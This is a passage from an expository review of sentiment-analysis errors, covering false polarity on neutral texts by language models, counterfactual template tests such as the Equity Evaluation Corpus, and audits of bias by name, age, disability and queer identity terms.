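The chart would show a collapse in public mood. If the sources and topics had stayed the same, the error would have shifted every month equally and left the trend unchanged. A change of topic on one site could have the same effect as a change of site if the new topic came with different vocabulary.

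Chen and colleagues write that all five language models leaned positive on the SemEval tweets and negative on the GoEmotions comments, but their figures show that GPT-4 Turbo leaned slightly negative on the tweets and DeepSeek was almost evenly split. They attribute the reversal to vocabulary. For example, words for negative emotions make up 3.0% of an average GoEmotions text but only 1.4% of an average SemEval text.

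The exact size of Llama's error is also uncertain. In a smaller test on 3,000 SemEval tweets, a third of them neutral, Chen and colleagues report an F1 of 0.59 for Llama 3 on the neutral label. That score requires recognising at least 42% of the neutral texts, so Llama's error rate on them was at most 58%, compared with 75.7% in the larger test. The two tests may have used different versions or settings. GPT-4's results in the two tests are only just compatible.

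### "Monday", "courageous" and the search for a cause

Chen and colleagues illustrate the fault with two answers from ChatGPT-3.5. It labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" negative, with the explanation that the speaker was not looking forward to a new week of work or school, though the sentence mentions neither. It also labelled a headline about "courageous Americans" who resist media pressure to be thin as positive, because courage is generally a good quality.

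Both examples are open to argument. Surprise is an emotion, but not clearly a good or bad one, and a headline writer who calls people courageous may be praising or mocking them. A model's explanation is also weak evidence of what caused its answer. Replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" and checking whether the label changed would give stronger evidence.

To look for a general pattern, the researchers used LIWC, a program that sorts words into categories such as work, family and leisure. For each neutral text, they calculated the percentage of words in a category. They then grouped texts with similar percentages and correlated the percentages with each group's error rate. Tweets with more leisure words tended to get more false positive labels from Gemma (a correlation of 0.74), and comments with more work words tended to get more false negative labels from DeepSeek (0.77).

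Correlations between group averages can look much stronger than the effect on any single text. If the error rate rose steadily from 50% to 60% as work words became more common, the correlation would be close to 1, even though the words had raised the risk by only 10 percentage points. The correlations usually had the same sign in both collections, but religious words went with fewer false negative labels from Gemma on Reddit (−0.58) and more on Twitter (0.34).

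Chen and colleagues acknowledge that correlations do not establish a cause, that they examined each category separately, and that all the texts came from English speakers. They still conclude that the errors are more likely to come from learned associations than from mistakes in the human labels. The word correlations support this, but they can't rule out that people and models used different cutoffs for "neutral", which the prompts did not define.

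### When people disagree about "neutral"

Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, show how much annotators can differ in how many sentences they call neutral. Two annotators independently labelled sentences from the tweets of Nepali politicians and journalists, and were told to judge the writer's sentiment, not the event. They gave opposite polarities to only 2.4% of the sentences, but one annotator called 45.0% neutral and the other 29.5%.

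Their counts imply that the annotator who used "neutral" less would have a neutral error rate of just over 50% if the other's labels were treated as correct. The reverse comparison gives a little over 25%. The two annotators differed over how much feeling a sentence needs before it stops being neutral, and neither misunderstood the sentences as often as these rates suggest.

GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 62.5% therefore doesn't measure the share of posts it misunderstood. Differences between the model's definition and the annotators' could explain much of the rate, but they would not easily explain why Llama leaned positive on one site and negative on the other. A fairer test would give the model the same written definition the annotators received.

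### Results from 2026

Chen and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models label neutral texts better in several studies, but none of these studies repeats the original test, and each defines "neutral" in its own way.

Detailed instructions seem to reduce false polarity. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to label Reddit posts by their attitude to AI chatbots. The researchers selected 150 posts, 50 for each of the three labels the model assigned with a simple prompt. Three annotators judged 82 of the posts neutral, but the model had labeled only 50 neutral, so it must have given at least 32 of the 82 a false polarity, an error rate of at least 39%. With a longer prompt that told the model to choose neutral unless the author explicitly stated an opinion, the rate was 26%. Because the researchers selected the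 posts by the first prompt's labels, neither rate necessarily applies to ordinary posts.

A few labelled examples in the prompt can also help the model learn how the annotators separated neutral posts from positive and negative ones. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), examples raised a GPT model's F1 for neutral posts from 0.64 to 0.77. Asking it to reason step by step without examples lowered F1 to 0.42. The model may have inferred an opinion that the writer had not expressed, as ChatGPT-3.5 did with "Monday". A Gemini model in the same study showed almost no such drop.

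Some of the information needed to judge a sentence's sentiment lies outside the sentence. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) studied Facebook and YouTube comments from the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. Fine-tuned classifiers improved by 7 to 11 percentage points when they also received the post a comment replied to. Even with that context, both these classifiers and instructed language models often labelled neutral comments negative.

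The strongest recent model in these studies is Claude Opus 5.5, which Baral and colleagues tested on 479 Nepali sentences in October 2026. It labelled 89.1% correctly and made about 52 errors. Even if all of these errors were on the 167 neutral sentences, its neutral error rate would be 31%, half of GPT-4 Turbo's rate on English tweets. However, the test included only sentences on which both annotators agreed, so it left out most of the difficult cases between neutral and positive.

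*Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) reports that three other recent models agreed with the reference labels more than two human coders agreed with each other on Reddit posts about the conflict. Agreement beyond chance was 0.72 between GPT-5.2 and the reference labels on sentiment, and 0.55 between the two coders. The models had an advantage because their own votes helped settle the reference labels for disputed posts.

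Opinion words still cause errors. In *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026), most of the models labelled "I know many developers would like to have this" positive, although annotators had judged it neutral. Neutral texts made up 65% of the 68 items that the models commonly misclassified. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) found a related error in GPT-5.2, which often classified neutral statements as arguments for or against something.

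When most texts are neutral, even a fairly low error rate on them can inflate the count of positive and negative texts. *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026) reports that the language model GaMS recognised neutral mentions more reliably than positive or negative ones. Of the 371 test mentions, 287 were neutral, and the model labelled 26% of those, or about 75, as positive or negative. The reported precision implies that it gave about 124 positive or negative labels, so roughly 60% of those labels were on neutral mentions.

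## Testing a classifier with sentences that differ in one word

"I talked to Ebony yesterday" and "I talked to Amanda yesterday" express no opinion, so a sentiment classifier should give them the same score. They form a counterfactual pair, in which only the name differs, so the name caused any difference in score. Annotators often disagree about how much feeling a sentence needs before it stops being neutral, but a tester who compares such pairs doesn't have to decide this. The tester only needs to know that both sentences should get the same score.

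### From templates to a verdict

A full test has five steps:

1. Write templates, which are sentences with a gap for a person, such as "I talked to ___ yesterday".
2. Choose matched terms for the gap, such as "my mother" and "my father", or ten names common in one group and ten common in another.
3. Score every sentence and subtract one score in each pair from the other.
4. Check whether the average difference is larger than chance variation between pairs would produce.
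5. Demand stronger evidence when testing many classifiers or groups, because some will fail by chance.

A tester can summarise the differences from the third step in several ways. The mean signed difference is their average, in which positive and negative differences cancel. The mean absolute difference is the average with the signs ignored. The spread is the largest difference minus the smallest. The table shows these measures for three invented classifiers, each tested on two pairs. A minus sign means that the sentence with the African American name got the lower score.

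| Classifier | First pair | Second pair | Mean signed difference | Mean absolute difference | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only classifier C's scores are unaffected by the names. Classifier A has the same mean signed difference as C because its two errors cancel. Classifier B has the same spread as C, although it gives a lower score to every sentence with an African American name. The mean absolute difference shows that names affect the scores of both A and B, but not that B consistently scores one group higher. A tester therefore needs both the signed and the absolute figure.

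For the fourth step, researchers often use a paired t-test, which divides the mean signed difference by the variation that chance would give it:

t = mean signed difference / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. Suppose the mean signed difference is 0.01 and s is 0.05. Then t is 8.0 with 1,584 pairs but only 1.3 with 44. Even a very strict test requires a t of only about 4, so the same difference would be significant with 1,584 pairs but not with 44.

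A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models summarised résumés under different applicants' names, and the word list VADER scored the summaries. The largest gap in average sentiment between groups was below 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The test could detect that gap, but the study reasonably calls it negligible.

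### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) turned this procedure into a public test set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Seven of its eleven sentence templates contain an emotion word, as in "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking". The other four are neutral, such as "I saw ___ in the market" and "___ has two children".

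Sixty terms fit the gap. Forty are first names that Caliskan and colleagues had used in their word-association test, ten for each combination of female or male and African American or European American. The other twenty form ten pairs, such as "my sister" and "my brother". Each emotional template also takes 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. The total is

(7 × 60 × 20) + (4 × 60) = 8,640 sentences

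Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus to test the entries to a 2018 research contest in the SemEval series. Contestants wrote programs that read a tweet and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly its writer felt anger, fear, joy or sadness, or how positive the writer's state of mind was (a valence score). Fifty teams sent in 219 submissions. The organisers asked the teams to run the same programs on a second test set without telling them where it came from, and revealed its purpose only after the contest, so no team could prepare for it.

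For gender, each sentence frame (a template with its emotion word, if any) gave eleven comparisons. Ten used the matched pairs, and the eleventh compared the average score for the twenty female names with the average for the twenty male names. The 140 emotional frames and 4 neutral ones therefore gave 11 × 144 = 1,584 pairs of scores per submission. For race, each frame gave one comparison, between the average scores for the twenty African American names and the twenty European American names, for a total of 144 pairs per submission.

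Two t-tests on each of 219 submissions make 438 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 22 of them would have shown a difference by chance even if no program was biased. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by the number of tests to get 0.05 / 438, or about 0.0001.

### What the 219 submissions did

The table gives the number of submissions with a significant difference in each direction.

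| Predicted score | African American names higher | African American names lower | No significant race difference | Female terms higher | Male terms higher | No significant gender difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Valence | 4 | 29 | 3 | 22 | 9 | 5 |

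On valence, 29 of the 36 submissions gave lower scores to sentences with African American names, 4 gave them higher scores and 3 showed no significant difference. Sentences with these names also tended to get higher scores for anger, fear and sadness and lower scores for joy. Gender differences were less uniform. Most valence submissions scored sentences about women as more positive, but on sadness, almost equal numbers of submissions gave higher scores to women and to men.

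These counts overstate the amount of independent evidence, because a team could enter all five tasks and many of the 29 submissions used the same word lists and similar networks.

Most of the differences were small. Among submissions with a significant difference, the average gaps were at most 0.03, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open how a consistent gap of that size would affect systems in use. In the 29 valence submissions, the average gap was 0.011 in the frames where African American names scored lower. Changing one word or phrase shifted a submission's score by at most 0.34, about a third of the scale.

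On valence, the spread reached 0.57 for gender but only 0.15 for race. This doesn't mean the programs reacted less to race, because the two kinds of comparison differ. Each race comparison averages the scores for twenty names on each side, which smooths out extreme scores for individual names, while most gender comparisons involve one phrase on each side.

A submission could also show no significant gender difference because its errors cancelled out, as classifier A's did. The 12 anger submissions with no significant difference scored the female sentence higher by an average of 0.042 in some pairs and lower by an average of 0.043 in others. For the 21 submissions that tended to score the female sentence higher, the averages were 0.019 and 0.014, so the 12 were more than twice as sensitive to gender. Most submissions without a significant difference also did poorly on the contest's ordinary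 tweets.

The t-test also has the weakness of treating every pair as separate evidence. A program that adds up word weights gives "mother" the same weight in all 144 frames, so its 144 comparisons of "my mother" with "my father" essentially repeat one fact, and even a tiny difference looks extremely reliable. The results are strong evidence that a program treats the listed terms differently, but weaker evidence about names outside the lists.

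### Where the differences came from

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple program that learned weights for single words using only the contest's labelled tweets. Its scores too differed slightly by gender and race, so the labelled tweets alone could produce some false polarity. The organisers had collected those tweets by searching for emotion words, which can skew which words appear alongside a neutral word.

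But this program gave sentences with African American names slightly higher valence scores, the opposite of what the 29 submissions did. Its spread for race was also below 0.002, far less than in many other entries. The labelled tweets are therefore unlikely to have caused the submissions' lower scores for these names. Word vectors, word lists and networks trained on other tweets are more likely causes, since many teams used them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad knew too little about the teams' resources to test this.

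### The sentences without emotion words

False polarity should be easiest to see in the four neutral templates, where no emotion word affects the score alongside the name. These templates give only 44 gender pairs per submission. On valence, the number of submissions with a significant gender difference fell from 31 to 5, and all 5 scored female terms higher.

The average differences nevertheless grew, from 0.020 to 0.025 in the pairs where the female sentence scored higher and from 0.014 to 0.017 in the pairs where it scored lower. Fewer submissions reached significance because 44 pairs are far weaker evidence than 1,584, as in the earlier calculation of t. Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that gendered words can affect neutral sentences more than emotional ones.

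The support for that conclusion is modest. On anger, fear and joy, the averages over all submissions barely changed. They rose more among the submissions whose differences remained significant, but this is partly because only a large difference can reach significance with so few pairs.

The corpus also doesn't include correct scores for its sentences. Like RNSB, it can reveal only unequal treatment, so a tester has to measure the neutral error rate separately.

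### Rewording the templates

Eleven templates are a tiny sample of English, and someone else might have phrased them differently. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, measured how much the phrasing matters. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa network on the valence tweets from the same contest and reworded the seven emotional templates in 40 ways. For example, they changed "The situation makes her feel angry" to "She is feeling angry due to the situation". Some rewordings only added an exclamation mark. A small group of specialists reviewed the new versions.

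With six of the seven original templates, the network scored male terms significantly higher. Most valence submissions in 2018 did the reverse, so a gender difference found in one classifier may not hold for another. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 changed the result. Nine removed the significant difference, three introduced one, and one reversed it in favour of female terms.

The word "unreliable" in the title is too strong for these results. Twelve of the 13 changes were from significant to not significant or the reverse, which a slight shift in the average can cause. The direction was much steadier: 28 of the 40 rewordings favoured male terms and only one favoured female terms. Some rewordings also changed more than the style. For example, "She feels angry" could become "She is dealing with an annoying situation", which replaces the emotion word as well. Still, a tester who used only one template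 could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. Of the six rewordings of "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking" and similar sentences, three showed a significant difference and three did not.

The results of other tests depended more on the wording of the template. Seshadri and colleagues examined one that uses the template "___ is [trait]" to measure whether a language model links character traits more strongly with men or women. The model linked 22% of the positive traits more strongly with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

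Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found that small edits can also change which model looks least biased. They edited two tests of gender stereotypes about occupations. In one, making the verbs negative ("did not buy" instead of "bought") cut one model's measured bias from 41.6 to 13.4 and changed its rank relative to a RoBERTa model. The negation has nothing to do with the stereotype, so the test partly measured the model's difficulty with language in general.

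Defenders of templates reply that critics expect too much of these tests. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that the creators of Winogender, the other test they examined, said from the start that it could demonstrate bias but not prove its absence. Kiritchenko and Mohammad likewise say that their corpus is "not meant to be a catch-all". On this view, the original finding holds even if rewording the sentences removes the difference in scores, because the classifier still gives unequal scores to some sentences that deserve equal ones.

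That is a good reason to use templates to find faults, but it does not justify ranking classifiers by their average bias or declaring one fair because it passed. For those purposes, Selvam and colleagues suggest reporting a range of uncertainty instead of a single number, and Seshadri and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of templates.

### What a name signals besides race

The names "Ebony" and "Amanda" may suggest differences other than race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five American surveys that collected 11,530 people's impressions of 1,000 full names. Respondents assumed that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class. In one survey, respondents also learned the person's degree but still placed people with Black names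 in a lower class than people with white names. That gap was much smaller when the degree came from an elite private university.

Names also suggest age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 people to guess the ages of people with 228 first names, twelve of which are in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The guesses average 34 years for the eight African American names and 40 for the four European American names. The average guess was 27 for "Tanisha" and 51 for "Frank". Twelve of the corpus's forty names are too few to show that the gap holds for all of them, but Johfre found a similar gap across all 36 names from a well-known 2004 hiring experiment.

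The evidence on class is mixed, since Johfre found only a weak signal. The results may differ because Johfre asked survey respondents about the parents' education, while Crabtree and colleagues asked about the person's own education, income or class.

Choosing names that clearly signal race can make the problem worse. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to perceive a name as Black if it is more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, such as "Nia", than if it is more common among those of less educated ones, such as "Tanisha". A researcher who keeps only the most recognisable names may therefore also be selecting for class. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out that many Black and white parents choose the same names. A test built on distinctive names leaves out everyone with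 a shared name.

A classifier may react to something other than what people think of a name, such as how the model splits it. Language models split rare words into pieces, so BERT has a single vector for "Nancy" but builds many less common names from several. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tested whether this accounts for differences that look racial. They sorted 686 names by race, gender and number of pieces, and recorded which wrong answers a BERT model chose when each name appeared in a question about a social situation.

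For most pairs of groups, the pattern of errors identified a name's group almost perfectly, compared with about half the time if names made no difference. This was true of Black and white female names that BERT stores whole rather than splitting into pieces, so race mattered when the number of pieces was the same. The number of pieces also mattered among names of the same race and gender. Both effects were weaker in two other models. These tests did not involve sentiment classification, but race and the number of pieces could affect any comparison between a common white name and a rarer Black one.

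Newer models also react to several properties of names at once. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (*Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) had six models fill a gap in a sentence with one of two names and collected 300,000 answers. Gender had the largest influence, followed by age, popularity and race. The size of the bias depended heavily on the sentence.

Butler and Homola (2017) address this objection too, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*. They reanalysed an experiment in which American legislators received messages from people with different names. They used public records to estimate the wealth and political resources each name implied, and found no evidence that these associations affected whether the legislators responded. That result supports the use of names in experiments on politicians, but it offers little evidence about a network trained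 on web text.

For an audit, a simpler argument is more persuasive. If sentences about people called Lakisha get lower scores, those people are at a disadvantage whether the cause is race, class, age or the rarity of the name. The cause matters for claiming that race itself produced the difference and for choosing a remedy, since a classifier that handles rare names badly may need a different correction from one that has learned a prejudice. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) reports that the traits people associate with first names vary widely even within one race and gender. It therefore also helps to publish the score for each name along with the group average.

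### When different cues disagree

Instead of names, a tester could use descriptions such as "a Black man" or "a white man", or dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared such cues in 14.8 million requests to three language models, including GPT-5.2. The requests asked for medical, legal or salary advice, and the right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers signalled the user's group through a first name, an explicit description, earlier conversations or, for race only, African American English.

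The researchers tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues produced opposite results about which racial group fared better, by margins too large to explain easily by chance. The count for gender was also eight. A single cue's result was in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

The majority direction isn't necessarily the true one, so these percentages measure disagreement, not error. The cues also differ in content, since dialect changes the wording of the whole request and earlier conversations add a lot of text about other subjects. Both can change an answer even if the model infers nothing about the user. OLMo-2, one of the three models, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its answers than in those of the other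 two.

Names do fairly well in this comparison. Their results seldom differed from the majority direction for race and never did for gender. Three lists of names also produced almost identical changes in the models' answers, with correlations of about 0.99. But Black and white names produced almost identical changes too. Much of the agreement may therefore come from mentioning any name at all.

Names can also be too weak a signal. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 9% to 36% of requests with a Black name, depending on the list, and Llama 3.1 did so for 5% to 11%. A model might therefore pass a test based on names and fail one that states the group directly. The study did not cover sentiment classifiers, but as a precaution a tester can easily repeat the same templates with explicit identity terms and report each result separately.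 The same templates can also cover age, disability or nationality, some of which first names rarely reveal.

### Swapping names in real comments

Another way to answer the objection that templates are artificial is to use sentences people have actually written. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) drew 1,000 short comments containing pronouns such as "he" or "her" from each of four collections: Facebook comments on politicians' posts, Facebook comments on other public figures' posts, Reddit, and a fitness forum. The researchers replaced one pronoun per comment with names from a list of controversial famous people and scored every version. Selecting comments by pronoun keeps the sample from reflecting the subjects people discuss when they mention particular names.

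On a scale from −1 to 1, their sentiment classifier gave "I hate Katy Perry" a score of −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" −0.60, although both sentences express the same feeling. Swapping names within the same real comment produced an average gap of 0.36 to 0.42 between the highest and lowest scores, about a fifth of the scale.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the average gaps of at most 0.03 in the contest, though it looks far worse. It is the gap between the two most extreme names, which grows as the list gets longer, and a list of controversial people is likely to produce extremes. The standard deviation of the scores within a comment is a fairer measure. It averaged 0.07 to 0.08, or about 4% of the scale, which suggests that artificial templates had not greatly exaggerated the problem.

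Prabhakaran and colleagues also tested a classifier that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the signed average again hid much of its sensitivity to names. Averaged over all the Reddit comments, replacing the pronoun with a particular name raised the score by little more than 0.03 at most and lowered it by less than 0.02. Within a single comment, however, the gap between the scores for different names averaged more than 0.10. Names moved the score more in comments with low toxicity scores, much as gendered terms seemed to matter more in the contest's neutral sentences. Even so, of the comments that the classifier called toxic with either the pronoun or the name, roughly 10% to 40% got that label in only one version, depending on the threshold.

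With real comments, it is harder to be sure that both versions deserve the same score. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that some swaps change the correct score, such as changing "he is like Hitler" to "he is like Gandhi". But they argue that trends across a whole collection can still reveal systematic bias if the comments are varied enough. Replacing a single pronoun with a name can also leave other pronouns that don't match it. For example, "He said he would call his wife" becomes "Rihanna said he would call his wife", and a classifier may react to the odd wording.

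Templates avoid such accidents because the tester controls every word. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice between templates and natural text as a trade-off between control and realism, and adds that natural text may contain prejudices that are hard to separate from the model's. The two kinds of test have different weaknesses, so if the same names score low in both, the cause is probably not the templates' stiff wording or the comments' content.

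## What audits found for age, disability, sexuality, nationality and ethnicity

A sentiment classifier can treat a group unfairly in two ways. It can give a sentence a lower score for mentioning an old or deaf person, whoever wrote it. It can also misread what old or deaf people write, even if they never mention their age or hearing. Swapping one word reveals only the first fault, because a writer's age or ethnicity isn't a word in the text. Most audits look for the first fault, so there is much more evidence about it.

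### "Old" and "young" in 15 sentiment tools

In April 2018, Díaz and colleagues published an audit of 15 sentiment tools, nine of them word lists. They took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers and made a second version of each with "young", "younger" or "youngest". Each tool labelled all 242 sentences positive, neutral or negative. The "young" sentences were reportedly 66% more likely to get a positive label, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 111%.

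For a typical word list, the fitted ratio of positive to neutral to negative labels is 0.76 to 1 to 0.70 when sentences contain "old" and 1.26 to 1 to 0.62 when they contain "young". The 66% increase is in the ratio of positive to neutral labels. The share of all sentences labelled positive rises from 31% to 44%. Chance could explain the fall in the negative figure from 0.70 to 0.62.

That is a large effect for one word, but it doesn't apply to every kind of tool. The regression has a separate term for tools that learn from labelled text, and this term cancels the effect (1.66 × 0.59 = 0.98). When the researchers analysed each tool separately, only 4 of the 15 gave significantly more positive labels to the "young" sentences. For one of these, the word list EmoLex, the ratio of positive to neutral labels roughly tripled. Another tool gave the "young" sentences more negative labels.

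More than four tools may be biased, since 121 pairs are too few to detect small differences. On the other hand, some swaps changed more than the age. For example, replacing "Old" with "Young" in "Old age is worth waiting for" turns a cheerful remark into one that makes little sense.

### Adjectives that only hint at age

Díaz and colleagues also tested adjectives that suggest age without stating it, which they found by arithmetic on word vectors. For example, subtracting "young" from the vector for "stubborn" and adding "old" gives a vector nearest to "obstinate", while subtracting "old" and adding "young" leads to "courageous". They did this for the 500 most common English adjectives in ten sets of GloVe vectors. They then put the resulting words into three sentences, such as "The courageous person went to the movies", and used a close synonym of the original adjective as a control.

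Compared with the control, the "older" adjectives lowered the ratio of positive to neutral labels by 9%, and the "younger" ones raised it by 9%. The effect was much smaller than for "old" and "young" themselves but significant in more tools. Twelve of the 15 tools gave fewer positive labels to the "older" adjectives, and nine gave more to the "younger" ones. Much of the increase in significant results is probably due to the larger sample, since each tool scored 135,000 sentences instead of 242.

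These results are better evidence about the vectors than about the tools. "Courageous" is more flattering than "obstinate", so a tool that scores it higher is not making an error about age. The link between youth and courage came from GloVe's training text. Vectors trained on tweets showed the largest age differences and those trained on Wikipedia the smallest, although the sets also differed in their number of dimensions.

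### Training without the tweets about age

To look for the source of the bias, the researchers trained a simple classifier on three versions of the same data. The full collection has more than a million tweets, which its creators labelled automatically using the emoticons in the tweets. The table gives the average probability of a positive label for 169 new pairs of sentences from the bloggers.

| Training tweets | "Young" version | "Old" version | Difference |
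|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.587 | 0.520 | 0.067 |
| Only the 13,781 with "old" or "young" | 0.516 | 0.449 | 0.067 |
| All except those 13,781 | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.006 |

Removing about 1% of the tweets cut the difference by nine tenths, to a level that chance could easily produce. This result was almost guaranteed because the classifier adds up word weights and has no weight for words missing from its training data. Deleting every tweet with "old" therefore has the same effect as making the classifier ignore the word. The small remaining difference may come from related forms such as "older".

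The remedy also stops the classifier from using "old" as evidence in real complaints, and Díaz and colleagues do not report its accuracy on ordinary tweets. They warn that the method may not work for networks that use word order. In the toxicity experiment by Steed and colleagues, a similar deletion brought little improvement in the pretrained network.

### Why "deaf" and "blind" get negative scores

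*Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) tested four groups of five terms in ten sentence templates. The first group contained clinical names, such as "hearing loss" and "depression", and the second contained everyday words, such as "deaf", "blind" and "autistic". The other two contained words for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical", and unrelated adjectives, such as "tall". Five of the templates were neutral, as in "They are parents of a deaf child". The table gives the average scores for these five on a scale from −1 to 1.

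| Tool | Clinical names | Everyday words | No disability | Unrelated adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.22 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Google | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.70 | −0.38 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Venkit and Wilson's table shows that each tool gave lower scores to at least one group of disability terms, but not always the same one. This is a narrower finding than their conclusion that all the tools have a strong negative bias. TextBlob, a free programming library, scored the clinical names as neutral and the everyday words as negative, while Google's service did nearly the reverse. Google's result for clinical names in neutral sentences also fell just short of significance at the researchers' threshold of 0.001 (p = 0.0015).

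Much of this happens because a word list gives each word one value. People often use "blind" and "deaf" as criticism, as in "blind obedience" or "deaf to every complaint", and a negative value suits those phrases. But the list applies the same value when the word describes a person, so TextBlob gave "My neighbour is a blind person" a score of −0.50. The value can also depend on the form of the word, since TextBlob scored "autistic" as negative and "autism" as neutral.

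Many clinical names contain words that are negative in other contexts, such as "loss", "disorder" and "deficit". A program that scores each word separately will rate "hearing loss" as negative because of "loss", much as the Harvard list rated "vice-president" as negative because of "vice". This is probably why VADER gave clinical names lower scores than everyday words.

Trained classifiers can learn the same associations from the topics mentioned alongside a disability. Venkit and Wilson cite earlier research that found gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction over-represented in texts about mental illness.

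Some of the lower scores are defensible. Depression is a form of suffering, so a reader might reasonably call "They are parents of a child with depression" slightly negative. That judgment is harder to defend for "I am a deaf student". Comparing the scores for "depression" and "tall" can't show whether the lower score reflects bad news or prejudice.

### Template sentences and real tweets

The gap between DistilBERT's scores for clinical names and unrelated adjectives depends heavily on the surrounding text. In the table, it is 1.45 on a scale that spans 2 points. It shrinks to 0.24 in the five templates with an emotion word, such as "My deaf friend made me feel happy", and was 0.17 when Venkit and Wilson inserted the same terms into 141 real tweets about disability.

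VADER's gaps, by contrast, were similar across the same three kinds of text (0.34, 0.30 and 0.28), because its word list adds much the same value for "depression" whatever else the sentence contains. DistilBERT's scores mostly lay near the ends of the scale, so one word could move a neutral sentence from one end to the other, but the same word had much less effect among opinion words. Testing with neutral templates alone would therefore overestimate how far DistilBERT's average would shift on real tweets, but it would correctly show that DistilBERT can't be trusted with plain statements about disabled people.

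The audit also covered two classifiers that detect toxic comments. In the tweets, the first gave an average toxicity score of 0.30 to the everyday words, 0.13 to the clinical names and 0.09 to the unrelated adjectives. "Autistic" and "mentally handicapped" got especially high scores, probably because people use them as insults online. The second classifier came from a contest to reduce this kind of error, but it did little better, averaging 0.25 for the everyday words and 0.06 for the unrelated adjectives.

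### Higher scores for queer identities

In *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023) found that three commercial services scored sentences about queer identities higher than sentences about other identities, contrary to their prediction. They used "queer" as an umbrella term that included gay and transgender people. They combined 30 identity terms with templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus to make 29,472 test sentences.

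| Service | What the number means | Queer identities | Other identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Score from −1 to 1 | −0.218 | −0.246 |
| IBM | Score from −1 to 1 | −0.409 | −0.444 |
| Amazon | Confidence that the text is negative | 0.552 | 0.614 |

The averages are negative because most of the emotion words in the templates are unpleasant. All three differences favour queer identities and are statistically significant, but the differences for Google and IBM are less than 2% of the scale.

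Such averages can hide larger differences between individual terms. IBM's average was −0.502 for "gay" and −0.406 for "homosexual", a gap almost three times as large as the one between queer and other identities. Its average was also lower for transgender men and women (−0.510) than for people described as cisgender, or not transgender (−0.445). Google scored sentences about queer women lower than sentences about queer men (−0.250 and −0.201), and Amazon did the same by a small margin. Most valence submissions in the 2018 contest had scored female terms higher, so the direction of the gender difference varies between tools.

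Some identity terms did not change the scores from the Google and Amazon services. For example, adding "gay", "straight", "queer" or "asexual" to a sentence left Google's score the same. Ungless and colleagues suspect that both companies have set their systems to ignore certain identity terms, though nobody outside the companies can confirm this. If they are right, the fix covers only the listed terms, since rarer ones still changed the scores.

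Ignoring a term also removes a clue to the meaning of the words around it. Ungless and colleagues give the example of "sickening", which is high praise in some Black and Latino queer communities and usually an insult elsewhere. A classifier that ignores the words identifying the community is less likely to tell the two uses apart.

### Word lists and longer descriptions

Ungless and colleagues also tested three word lists. Two of them, VADER and the older AFINN, showed no overall difference because they contained almost none of the identity terms. The exceptions were "straight", "loving" and "spirit", which both lists count as positive. A sentence describing someone as "same gender loving", a term some Black Americans prefer to "gay", therefore scored slightly higher. Amazon's network gave the phrase some of its most positive ratings, so it seems to have made the same mistake even though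 it can use context.

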